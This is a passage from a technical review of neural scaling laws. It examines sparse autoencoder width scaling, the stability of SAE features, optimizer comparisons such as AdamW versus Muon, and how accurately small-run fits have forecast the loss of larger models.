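
A correlation between curvature and the no-floor exponent does not show that curvature slows the improvement with width. Two layers could both have the worked example's reducible loss at k = 32 and differ only in their floors. The no-floor exponent would then be 0.119 for the first layer, with a floor of 0.1, and 0.078 for the second, with a floor of 0.3. A researcher who saw only those exponents would conclude that the second layer improves more slowly with width, although its reducible loss falls at the same rate.

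Zaher and colleagues make this point, and their results support it. At the three layers of the smaller model where they could fit a floor, the exponent fitted without one dropped from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased, while the exponent fitted with one stayed between 0.38 and 0.40. The fitted floor therefore accounts for essentially all of the decline.

The same issue affects their comparison with GPT-4, so the apparent agreement there is probably not meaningful. They note that the no-floor exponents in Gemma peak at about the same relative depth that Gao and colleagues studied, and come within 0.03 of the GPT-4 exponent of 0.181. But the GPT-4 exponent comes from a law with a floor. Fitting that law's predictions at two widths without a floor, as was done for Gemma, gives about 0.10 at k = 50, against roughly 0.15 for Gemma. With a floor, Gemma's exponent is again higher, at 0.38 to 0.40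 for the smaller model compared with 0.18 for GPT-4, although the layers and loss normalisation differ.

The evidence about the floors themselves is weak. Within each model, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. But three layers can be ordered in only six ways, so even if the researchers had named the predictor in advance, the orderings would match in both models by chance once in 36 times. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right.

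### Wider SAEs with too little training

The number of training tokens varied across the Gemma Scope SAEs, and the wider ones had too few. The table is based on the assumptions that 4 billion tokens were enough at the smallest width and that the n^0.65 rule from GPT-4 also applies to Gemma.

| Width | Tokens used | Tokens needed | Share of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 4 billion | 100% |
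| 65,536 | 8 billion | 9.8 billion | 81% |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 15 billion | 52% |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 38 billion | 21% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 60 billion | 27% |

A training shortfall that grows with width raises the fitted floor, as does the uneven tuning described earlier. The fitted floor depends most on the largest widths, which are also the furthest from full training. The shortfall also affects the two shared widths, though unequally, since the wider one got about 81 percent of the training it needed in the smaller model and 52 percent in the larger. In the first two layers of the larger model, the wider SAE had a higher loss than the narrower one at k = 50.

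Zaher and colleagues accept that the absolute exponents depend on this schedule, but argue that the link between geometry and exponents does not. Curvature does predict the slopes of these particular SAEs, but geometry may not fully explain them. Gao and colleagues found that early layers of GPT-2 small needed noticeably more tokens to converge. If the same happens in Gemma, the shortfall varies with depth, and training length could account for part of the pattern that seems to come from geometry.

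### The experiment with artificial activations

To separate the possible causes, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial sets of activations in 128 dimensions. They chose the intrinsic dimension (4 to 16) and the amount of curvature independently, and made 13 of the sets exactly flat. For each set they trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 at five widths from 256 to 4,096, all with the same stopping rule. This design removes the correlation with depth and the deliberate differences in training budget.

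They excluded the flat sets and those with six or fewer dimensions, where 32 latents are enough to capture the bending. That left 113 sets, and the table gives the share of variance that each property explained in them.

| Measured quantity | Intrinsic dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of log loss against log width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Loss at 4,096 latents | 23% | 51% | 76% |

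Zaher and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension governs the rate of improvement and curvature governs the remaining error, which they use as a stand-in for the floor. The experiment does show that changing either property while holding the other fixed can change the loss, which the Gemma data could not show.

It is weaker evidence about floors. The slope in the first row again comes from a fit without a floor. If curvature raised the floor and the floor flattened the curve, as in the proposed explanation for Gemma, curvature should have clearly changed this slope, but it had very little effect. A simpler reading is that more curvature multiplies the loss by a similar factor at every width, which would raise the loss at 4,096 latents without changing the slope, whether or not a floor exists. Five widths would have been enough to fit a power law with a floor to each set, with two degrees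 of freedom left over, though a 16-fold range is narrow for that purpose.

So the "geometric wall" of the title, an error that no amount of width removes, remains a hypothesis. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues also limit the claim to widths that can be trained. The best-supported result is that SAE scaling differs between layers of the same model, so a law fitted at one layer should be checked before it is used at another.

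### Eight coefficients from three widths

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, studied whether one large SAE can replace several small ones. They sorted the latents of a trained SAE by importance and kept only the first g. They then extended the GPT-4 law with two terms for g:

L = exp(−3.60 + 0.69 ln k + 0.19 ln n + 0.08 ln g + 0.02 ln k ln n − 0.10 ln k ln g) + exp(−2.13 − 0.13 ln k)

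The law has eight coefficients. The data came from SAEs of just three widths (about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents) at several sparsities. The fit had an R-squared of 0.978 on the logarithm of the loss.

The R-squared mostly reflects how much removing latents from a trained SAE changes the loss. According to the fitted law, keeping only 5,000 of 65,536 latents at k = 64 multiplies the reducible loss by 2.4, while training an SAE four times as wide and using all its latents lowers it by only 8 percent. A formula that predicts the effect of removing latents accurately will therefore have a high R-squared even if it gets the effect of width badly wrong. The many values of g also come from the same few SAEs, so they are not independent runs.

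The fit's typical error may be about as large as the effect of width. An R-squared of 0.978 means the typical error is 15 percent of the standard deviation of the log losses. If the losses were spread evenly over a fourfold range, the typical error would be about 6 percent of the loss. By comparison, quadrupling the width at k = 64 lowers the total predicted loss by 7 percent.

The weakness appears when the law is extrapolated to smaller k. When all latents are in use, g equals n, and the exponent for width becomes 0.08 ln k − 0.27. This is positive at k = 64 but negative below about k = 29, where the law predicts that wider SAEs are worse. That is outside the range Peter and Søgaard trained, since they list sparsities from 64 to 512. The prediction could still partly reflect a real effect, because they used only 50 million training tokens at every width, and wide SAEs need more. The coefficients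 are printed to only two decimals, which is too imprecise to settle the matter. Rounding alone could put the sign change anywhere from about k = 18 to k = 55. An error of 0.005 in either coefficient that multiplies two logarithms changes the predicted reducible loss at 65,536 latents and k = 64 by up to 26 percent.

The high R-squared is therefore no evidence that the law would predict a fourth width.

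### How a smooth curve can hide wasted width

Even a perfectly measured scaling law for the loss could mislead people about the benefit of a wider SAE. Most users want an SAE that finds more concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows how the loss can keep falling while most new latents represent no new concepts.

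Their model treats training as dividing n latents among the features in the activations. Some features are either present or absent, and each needs only one latent. Others are curved and have many possible values, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with many latents that each respond to a short arc, and the loss falls slightly every time the arcs get shorter. Since a common feature affects many tokens, refining it can lower the loss more than finding a rare feature would.

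Suppose the frequency of features falls with their rank as rank^(−(1+a)), and the loss on a single feature falls with the number m of latents assigned to it as m^(−b). The best division of latents then depends on which exponent is smaller:

| Case | Total loss falls as | Number of features found grows as |
|---|---|---|
| a < b | n^(−a) | n |
| b < a | n^(−b) | n^((1+b)/(1+a)) |

Both cases give a power law in the loss. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, ten times as many latents lower the loss by 11 percent but find only five times as many features. The share of latents that find a new feature therefore keeps shrinking as the SAE grows. A single curved feature can cause this. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature curved, and an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

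They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. That depends on a and b, which are both hard to measure. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the firing frequency of latents fell as rank to the power −0.57 to −0.74, which Michaud and colleagues take to suggest that a is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their model frequency falls as rank to the power −(1 + a), so these slopes would imply a negative a, which the model does not allow. Peter and Søgaard found powers of −1.00 to −1.20 in their own SAEs, which would put a between 0 and 0.2. Michaud and colleagues measured b at roughly 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is inside that range. The firing frequencies of latents also need not match those of the underlying features.

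Some direct evidence also counts against the bad case. When the artificial features varied in strength as well as position, which is probably more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. If many latents covered one curved feature, their dictionary vectors would point in almost the same direction, but few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs had such close neighbours. In one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined, all of those neighbours had stopped firing. The problem may therefore be rare in language models, but the loss curve would look just as smooth if it were common.

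Latents that never fire also make an SAE's nominal width misleading. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic used scaling fits to decide how to divide compute between the number of latents and the number of training steps. This use is sensible because it only requires the loss to be predictable. But as Gao and colleagues point out, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest of those SAEs were alive. If that SAE were compared with a 1-million-latent SAE that had no dead latents, the range would be 34-fold in nominal width but 12-fold in live latents. The same drop in loss would then give an exponent 1.4 times as large when width is measured in live latents. Gao and colleagues kept dead latents to 7 percent in their 16-million-latent SAE, so its nominal width is closer to its number of live latents.

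### Why the same loss can come with different features

A smooth law with small residuals does not establish that another seed would find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs were less consistent than an older design that penalises large activations.

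SAEs with different latents can fit the same scaling law, because the loss measures only how well an SAE rebuilds the activations, and many dictionaries can do that equally well. For example, if an SAE covers a circle with eight evenly spaced latents, turning all eight by 22.5 degrees gives exactly the same loss, even though each new latent lies halfway between two old ones. Two SAEs can also have similar losses when one has a single latent for a broad topic and the other has several for its subtopics.

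Rare features add to the problem because they hardly affect the loss. If 32 latents are active on each token and all contribute equally, a latent that fires once per million tokens accounts for one part in 32 million of the SAE's total activity. Replacing 10,000 such latents with entirely different ones would change only about 0.03 percent of that activity. Someone searching for a rare and dangerous behaviour may care about exactly these latents.

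Width changes the features too. O'Neill and colleagues matched each latent in a larger SAE with its nearest counterpart in a smaller one. Some latents recurred almost unchanged, especially at low k, while others split a topic from the smaller SAE into narrower ones or had no real counterpart. The SAEs differed in size and sparsity as well as random seed, so we can't tell from this experiment how much changing the seed alone would matter.

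Checking for stability requires training with at least two seeds at the same settings and comparing their dictionaries directly. The result depends on how close two latents must be to count as the same. In the circle example, a latent and its nearest counterpart after the turn have a cosine similarity of 0.92. With 24 latents and a turn of half a step, the similarity is 0.99. At a threshold of 0.95, the first pair of dictionaries would count as completely different and the second pair as identical, although neither turn changes the loss.

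## When can fitted curves rank two training methods?

Two curves that are each too uncertain to forecast a loss may still show which of two methods is better, because errors that both curves share cancel out in the comparison. How much this helps depends on the claim. The easiest claim to support is that one method is better at the sizes already trained. It is harder to show that one method improves faster with scale, and hardest to predict the size at which the curves will cross and reverse the ranking.

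### Gaps, slopes and crossing points

Suppose a researcher trains five runs with each method, evenly spaced over a tenfold range of compute, and both sets of losses follow straight lines on log axes. Let x be compute relative to the middle run. The baseline follows L = 3.00 x^(-0.052) and the new method L = 2.94 x^(-0.050). The new method is 2 percent better in the middle of the range but improves slightly more slowly, so the baseline eventually catches up. The lines cross where

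ln x = ln(3.00/2.94) / (0.052 − 0.050) ≈ 10.1

which is at about 24,000 times the compute of the middle run. Tiny changes in the baseline's slope put the crossing somewhere else entirely:

| Baseline slope | Difference in slope | Compute at the crossing, relative to the middle run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 0.004 | 160 |
| 0.053 | 0.003 | 840 |
| 0.052 | 0.002 | 24,000 |
| 0.051 | 0.001 | 590 million |
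| 0.050 | 0 | the lines never cross |

If the seed standard deviation is 0.003, close to the OpenEuroLLM figure, the average gap of 2 percent is 32 times its standard error, so the ten runs settle which method is better in this range. They barely support a difference in slope, which is only 2.6 times its standard error, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0035. Across that interval, the crossing point ranges from 300 to more than 10^18 times the middle run's compute, so its location is almost completely uncertain.

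Real comparisons are harder than this example, which assumes a known noise level and no floor. If the true curves have floors, the fitted slopes depend on both the floor and the exponent, as in the SAE sweeps. Predicting a distant crossing also requires both formulas to hold up to that point.

If the slopes are equal, the better method saves a constant share of the compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a method with a 2 percent lower loss needs only about two-thirds of the compute to match the other method's loss. Small errors in the loss therefore become large errors in the reported speed-up, as Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*.

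Much of the recent evidence concerns optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a model's weights. AdamW, the long-standing default, scales the change to each weight separately, while the newer Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports exponents of about 0.05 for both, and finds that AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a chosen loss (interval 1.49 to 1.63). That loss is within the fitted range, so the speed-up depends little on the exponents. But the exponents could easily differ by 0.002 and both still round to 0.05.

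### What shared seeds gain

Suppose the losses of two methods at one size each have seed variance σ², with correlation ρ between runs that share a seed. The difference between two such runs then has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

Giving both methods the same initial weights and data order raises ρ if a seed that is lucky for one method is also lucky for the other. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of runs would. In the example above, it would narrow the interval for the crossing to between 700 and 3 billion times the middle run's compute.

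The gain from shared seeds could be much smaller in practice. If a little instability produces most of the variation, as an earlier section suggested, the same seed may help one method and hurt the other. Sharing the validation text is more likely to help, because it cancels most of the evaluation noise, which is about 0.009 for a validation set as small as the one in *SPICE*.

Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom. With three seeds per method, an unpaired analysis has four degrees of freedom, while a paired one has only two because it uses the three differences. This raises the 95 percent multiplier from 2.8 to 4.3, so the paired interval is usually narrower only if the correlation ρ between paired results is above about 0.55.

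Sharing hyperparameters, however, can favour one method, even though it looks like a fair control. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the best weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, was about 0.1 for the optimizer AdamW and 0.6 for another optimizer, Lion.

### Ranking datasets from one small size

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often a ranking of small models holds for larger ones. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. In about 80 percent of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, the one with the higher average benchmark accuracy at 150 million parameters also had the higher accuracy at 1 billion. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Each 150-million-parameter run used only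 about 2 percent of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. The 80 percent includes pairs with an obvious winner, so a choice between two similar datasets will be right less often.

They also tried eight scaling-law variants. The default one fits a power law with a floor to loss against compute, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert loss into accuracy. None of the eight led to better decisions than the single-size ranking did for the same compute. The average forecasting error was 5.6 to 6.5 percent for five variants, about 43 percent for two, and 231 percent for the two-variable law. That law cannot separate the effect of model size from that of data when every run uses 100 tokens per parameter.

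Extrapolation can improve on a single-size ranking only if some of the curves cross before the target size. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the 80 percent that crossings are fairly rare, but the measured trends cross often, and the researchers could not easily tell real crossings from noise. Extrapolation also adds noise. In the four-run example, the forecast at x = 64 has a standard error of 5.2σ, while the loss of the largest run has a standard deviation of σ. A fit therefore helps only if the gap between two methods changes by more than this extra noise. The study's fits also used just one seed per size, because the other small runs stopped early. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

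Ranking small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, helped more than curve fitting. It made the winners on five benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable with 0.01 percent of the target compute.

### Five optimizers and one set of exponents

In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to compare slopes directly. They did more than 250 training runs with five optimizers and two model families, one OLMo-style and one Llama-style. The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

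Volkova and colleagues first fitted the two-variable law to each optimizer's runs separately, leaving out one run at a time to see how much the parameters moved. For AdamW, the coefficient A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. As with B in the refit of the Chinchilla runs, A can change a lot with little effect on the fit if its exponent, α, changes too. They plot the strong correlation between A and α, and a similar one between B and β, but don't give the correlation coefficients.

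Their alternative uses the same A, B, E, α and β for every optimizer and adds two efficiency factors:

L = E + A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β

They fit the five shared parameters to AdamW, whose factors are 1 by definition, then fit only ρ_N and ρ_D for each other optimizer. A ρ_D of 2 means the optimizer gets as much out of each token as AdamW gets out of two. The values of ρ_N were all between 0.94 and 1.03, so the optimizers differ almost entirely in data efficiency.

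| Optimizer | α, separate fit | β, separate fit | ρ_D, OLMo style | ρ_D, Llama style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 2.08 ± 0.08 | 1.41 ± 0.08 |
| Scion | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.99 ± 0.13 | 1.73 ± 0.09 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.16 ± 0.13 |
| SOAP | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.57 ± 0.25 | 1.75 ± 0.13 |

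The ± values are standard deviations across the leave-one-out fits, which share almost all their runs, so they understate the uncertainty. With 24 to 28 runs per fit, the usual jackknife correction makes the ± values about five times as large. The gap of 0.09 between the α values for AdamW and Muon is then well within the uncertainty, so the separate fits don't show that the two optimizers have different exponents.

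When both were fitted to models below 1 billion parameters, the shared law predicted the 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the squared error of the separate fits. But those models were only twice the size of the largest fitted model, and the shared law described the OLMo-style runs much worse. Its error there was 16 to 27 times that of the separate fits, a gap far too large to be explained by differences between seeds. This may be partly because the shared law takes its exponents from the AdamW runs alone, which determine them poorly.

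A law with shared exponents gains this stability by assuming the slopes are equal, so it cannot detect a difference between them. If Muon's advantage shrank with scale, the fit would give an average advantage and the forecast would be too favourable to Muon. Volkova and colleagues limit their factors to the fitted range, but the table shows that the factors depend on the setting even within that range. Muon's data efficiency drops from 2.08 to 1.41 between the two families, which also used different training text.

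### Do exponents depend on the optimizer?

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that scaling exponents depend on the optimizer, but their evidence comes from simulations rather than language models. Their network passes artificial inputs through fixed random weights, and the optimizer trains only an output layer with 25 to 5,000 weights. In the setting they consider closest to natural language, the exponent was 0.308 ± 0.026 for a stand-in for Muon and 0.163 ± 0.069 for a stand-in for AdamW. Their headline ratio of 2.6 compares a direct solution of the problem with plain gradient descent, which is much less relevant to language models.

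The difference between the two stand-ins is real within the simulation, but it may come from unfinished training. Both ran for 2,000 steps at every model size. Only the output layer is trained, and there are more examples than weights, so both would reach the same solution if they ran long enough. A slower optimizer stops further from that solution, and if the gap grows with model size, its exponent falls. Ramani and Jain reject the idea that convergence speed is the whole explanation, but an experiment with a fixed number of steps cannot rule it out. They leave open whether the result carries over to large language models.

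There is little evidence from language models that training methods differ in slope. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) found that loss fell faster with data under Muon in a model of about 100 million parameters, but it compared Muon with plain stochastic gradient descent, not AdamW.

### Muon's shrinking speed-up

Some papers had claimed that new optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues traced much of the claimed speed-up to weak baselines. In one widely used recipe, tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. They tuned eleven optimizers separately on models from 130 million to 520 million parameters and extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast.

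The table gives AdamW's loss minus Muon's, for training lengths in multiples of 20 tokens per parameter:

| Model size | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The gap in loss between two methods can shrink without the speed-up shrinking. At 130 million parameters, the gap falls by two-thirds as training gets longer, but a curve fitted to AdamW's four losses gives a speed-up of about 1.4 for both the shortest and longest runs. AdamW's curve is flatter by the longest run, so AdamW would still need about the same proportion of extra tokens to close the smaller gap. These speed-up estimates are fragile because fitting a three-parameter curve to four losses leaves only one degree of freedom.

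Wen and colleagues also fitted the two-variable law to AdamW and Muon, using 16 runs, and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Their coefficients give losses of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. The 0.002 difference is smaller than the typical error of either fit, 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon. The curves cross at about 5 billion parameters, and shifting Muon's curve up or down by 0.005 moves the crossing to about 3 or 10 billion. Errors in the exponents could move it much further. Muon's fitted floor is also 0.074 higher than AdamW's, although both optimizers trained the same architectures on the same text. If the floor measures the unpredictability of the text, it should not depend on the optimizer.

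Three months later, Qiu and colleagues reached a different conclusion over nearly the same range of model sizes. When they scaled the learning rate and weight decay with model width, the speed-ups for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the speed-ups quickly vanished.

Tuning could explain the disagreement. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings with a full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW, but not for Muon. Under their AdamW law, a 1.1-fold speed-up lowers loss by about 0.005 in the longest runs at that size, and a 1.4-fold speed-up lowers it by about 0.017. If Muon's settings raised its loss by 0.012, that would account for the whole difference between the two speed-ups. Wen and colleagues also found that one slightly wrong hyperparameter can raise loss by less than 0.02 and still reverse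 the order of optimizers.

*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) shows that tuning the baseline can reverse how a method's benefit changes with model size. It compared a variant of Muon's weight decay with the ordinary version. With an untuned baseline, the variant's benefit looked about ten times too large and shrank as the models grew. After tuning, the benefit was small but grew with model size. The largest model had only 94 million parameters, so this growth may not continue in larger models.

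The ranking also depends on what the researcher measures. In Volkova and colleagues' OLMo-style runs, Muon's efficiency factor was 2.08 for tokens but 1.01 for hours of computing, although the second fit also gives Muon a higher ρ_N. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW per training step at all four sizes of an image model, up to 15 billion parameters, but that each step took longer, which cancelled some or all of the advantage when measured by time.

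*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found a crossing by training models on both sides of it. After fine-tuning on a new task, models pretrained with Muon did better when pretraining was short, and models pretrained with AdamW did better when it exceeded 2.4 billion tokens. In larger models, the reversal came at fewer tokens per parameter. A crossing observed this way is much stronger evidence than an extrapolated one, although this one concerns a different loss.

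Developers of very large models already use Muon, although the question is still open. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used it. These models show that Muon works far beyond 7 billion parameters, but they don't show how much it saves at that scale.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it can have far more parameters than a dense model for the same compute per token. In 2022, Clark and colleagues fitted scaling laws to such models and predicted that their advantage over dense models would shrink as models grew and then disappear. But in 2024, Krajewski and colleagues found that the advantage grows with the training budget.

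Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which is 130 tokens per parameter for a dense model with 1 billion parameters but only 1.3 for one with 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models benefit more from long training, so a fixed number of tokens holds them back more as they grow. Krajewski and colleagues varied both training length and expert size, which the earlier study had kept fixed. Both sets of results are now old, but practice has since followed the later study. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Kimi K2 (July 2025) are both mixtures of experts.

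## How well have fits on small runs predicted larger ones?

The only direct test of an extrapolated curve is to train the larger model and compare. In most published cases where researchers did this, the forecast of the final loss was within 1 percent of the actual value. An error of that size can be excellent or nearly useless, depending on how far the forecast extended beyond the small runs. Forecasts of benchmark scores have been much less consistently accurate.

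### How to score a forecast

The first thing to check about a forecast is its extrapolation factor, which is the target's compute divided by that of the largest fitted run. The second is the error in the loss divided by the gain being predicted, meaning the drop in loss from the largest fitted run to the target. This ratio compares the forecast with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will be no better than the largest one so far.

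For a target with Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 and floor of 1.69, a 1 percent error in the predicted loss is about 0.019. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an exponent of about 0.154 for the reducible loss when compute is split optimally between model size and data.

| Extrapolation factor | Gain being predicted | 1 percent error as a share of the gain |
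|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.028 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.105 | 18% |
| 300 | 0.35 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 2.5% |

In the first row, predicting no improvement would give an error of only 1.4 percent, so a curve that is off by 1 percent adds very little.

The same error looks much larger in units of compute. One percent of the total loss here is about 8 percent of the reducible loss, and lowering the reducible loss by 8 percent takes 0.92^(−1/0.154), or about 1.7 times as much compute. The figure is smaller for a pure power law, which has no loss floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* finds that nearly all studies that leave out the floor report an exponent near 0.05, and with that exponent, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes 22 percent more compute. A developer whose forecast was 1 percent too optimistic would need roughly 20 to 70 percent more compute to reach the forecast loss.

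Some laboratories use this conversion to judge proposed changes to a model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) fits a power law with a floor to a series of baseline models. For each variant, it then reports how many times as much training the baseline would need to match it. One variant scored 1.03 by arithmetic operations and 0.82 by training time. A 3 percent gain in compute corresponds to a loss difference of roughly 0.1 percent, about one seed standard deviation in the OpenEuroLLM runs, so the 1.03 could easily be noise. The 0.82 is much harder to explain as noise.

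### Forecasts of the final loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the oldest and longest extrapolation covered here. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run started, and without using its partial results, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on a collection of internal code. The report calls the prediction highly accurate, but its text gives neither a numerical error nor the number of fitted runs, so outsiders can't properly assess its accuracy. The fit had the clear advantage of covering a wider range of compute than the extrapolation. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, the models in the comparison span about ten orders of magnitude of compute, so the fitted runs covered about six and the extrapolation four.

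The Delphi forecast described earlier is easier to assess. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for one of the smaller Delphi models, describes the target as a run of 10^23 operations, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast was off by 0.2 percent at 300 times the fitted compute. With the coefficients used in the table above, that error is about 1 percent of the gain, or 11 percent in compute. The error is also close to the variation between seeds, so a much smaller one would have been partly luck.

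A second Marin forecast was less accurate. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a registered loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, and the run finished with a lower loss. Beating the forecast is still a forecasting error, and the same law may predict too low a loss for the next run.

The method has also worked outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget for particle-physics models, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the largest compute budget in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at most. Each of the 136 points was the best of several runs with different learning rates and seeds, so the study needed far more than 136 runs.

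*InfoLaw* (2026), which predicts the loss for different mixtures of training data, reports an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent for models up to 7 billion parameters. The average covers new data mixtures as well as larger models, so it may understate the error of the longest extrapolations.

Other predictions were less accurate. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) fitted 15 small combinations of model and dataset for a search task and predicted 20 larger ones with an average error of 3.14 percent. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted language models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted models of 60 to 600 million. The typical error was 0.079 in the logarithm of the loss, or about 8 percent, though the paper still describes the law as transferring "cleanly". If loss scales with compute with an exponent of 0.05,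 an 8 percent error in loss corresponds to a nearly fivefold error in compute. With the same exponent, going from 30 to 60 million parameters at a fixed number of tokens per parameter would lower the loss by about 7 percent, so the typical error is as large as the improvement from the largest fitted model to the smallest predicted one. Many of the held-out runs also repeated their data, up to 64 times, and part of the error probably comes from predicting the effect of repetition.

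| Forecast | Fitted to | Reach of the extrapolation | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | run count not stated | at least 10,000× compute | no figure |
| Marin, Delphi | 81 runs in Mlodozeniec and Frei's set | about 300× compute | below 0.2% |
| *Predict before you train* | 136 tuned points | up to 113× compute | 0.26% on average |
| *InfoLaw* | models below 1.5 billion parameters | up to 7 billion parameters | 0.15% on average |
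| *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* | 15 points | larger models and datasets | 3.14% on average |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | two model sizes | 2 to 20× model size | about 8% |

The choice of formula can matter as much as how far the fit is extrapolated, as the earlier comparison between the standard two-variable law and the coupled law from Videau and colleagues showed.

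### Do failed forecasts go unpublished?

Some failed forecasts probably go unpublished, and nobody can say how many. If researchers published only the forecasts that landed within 1 percent, the published record would look the same whether nine in ten forecasts worked or three in ten. The failures described earlier, such as Kaplan and colleagues' recommended model sizes and the prediction that mixtures of experts would lose their advantage, became known because other groups tested them.

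Most of the checks are also weaker than a forecast registered in advance, because the analyst could have chosen the formula after seeing the larger runs. OpenAI said in 2023 that it hoped advance registration would become a common goal. Registration helps only if the outcome also becomes public. That is more likely in a project like Marin, which says it documents its experiments and mistakes in real time. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes many more loss spikes when the team scaled up an existing recipe. A curve fitted to the final losses of smooth small runs cannot predict such spikes. Refitting runs that other people have released, as Choshen and colleagues did with 485 models, is another partial remedy.

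### From loss to benchmark scores

Most people care about what a model can do, and its loss is only a proxy for that. The usual forecast of a benchmark score has two steps, as in *DataDecide*: a scaling law predicts the loss L, and an S-shaped curve converts it into a score:

score = g + (h − g)/(1 + e^(k(L − m)))

Here g is the score from guessing, h is the ceiling, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and h, and k sets how steep the rise is.

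Errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted score. At the midpoint of the S-curve, the score changes by k(h − g)/4 per unit of loss. With four answer options, a ceiling of 100 percent and k = 8, the score changes by 1.5 percentage points for every 0.01 of loss. A 1 percent error in a loss of 2.2 therefore moves the score by about 3.3 points, before counting any error in the S-curve.

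The S-curve is often the bigger problem. Suppose that all the fitted models have losses of 2.6 or higher, and consider two curves, one with m = 2.2 and k = 8, the other with m = 2.1 and k = 6.4:

| Loss | Score, first curve | Score, second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 | 25.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.6 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 2.2 | 62.5% | 50.9% |
| 2.0 | 87.4% | 74.1% |

The curves differ by less than 0.3 points wherever there are data, so a test of 1,000 questions, which has a standard error of about 1.4 points, can't distinguish them. But their forecasts for the larger models differ by 12 or 13 points, even with a perfect forecast of the loss.

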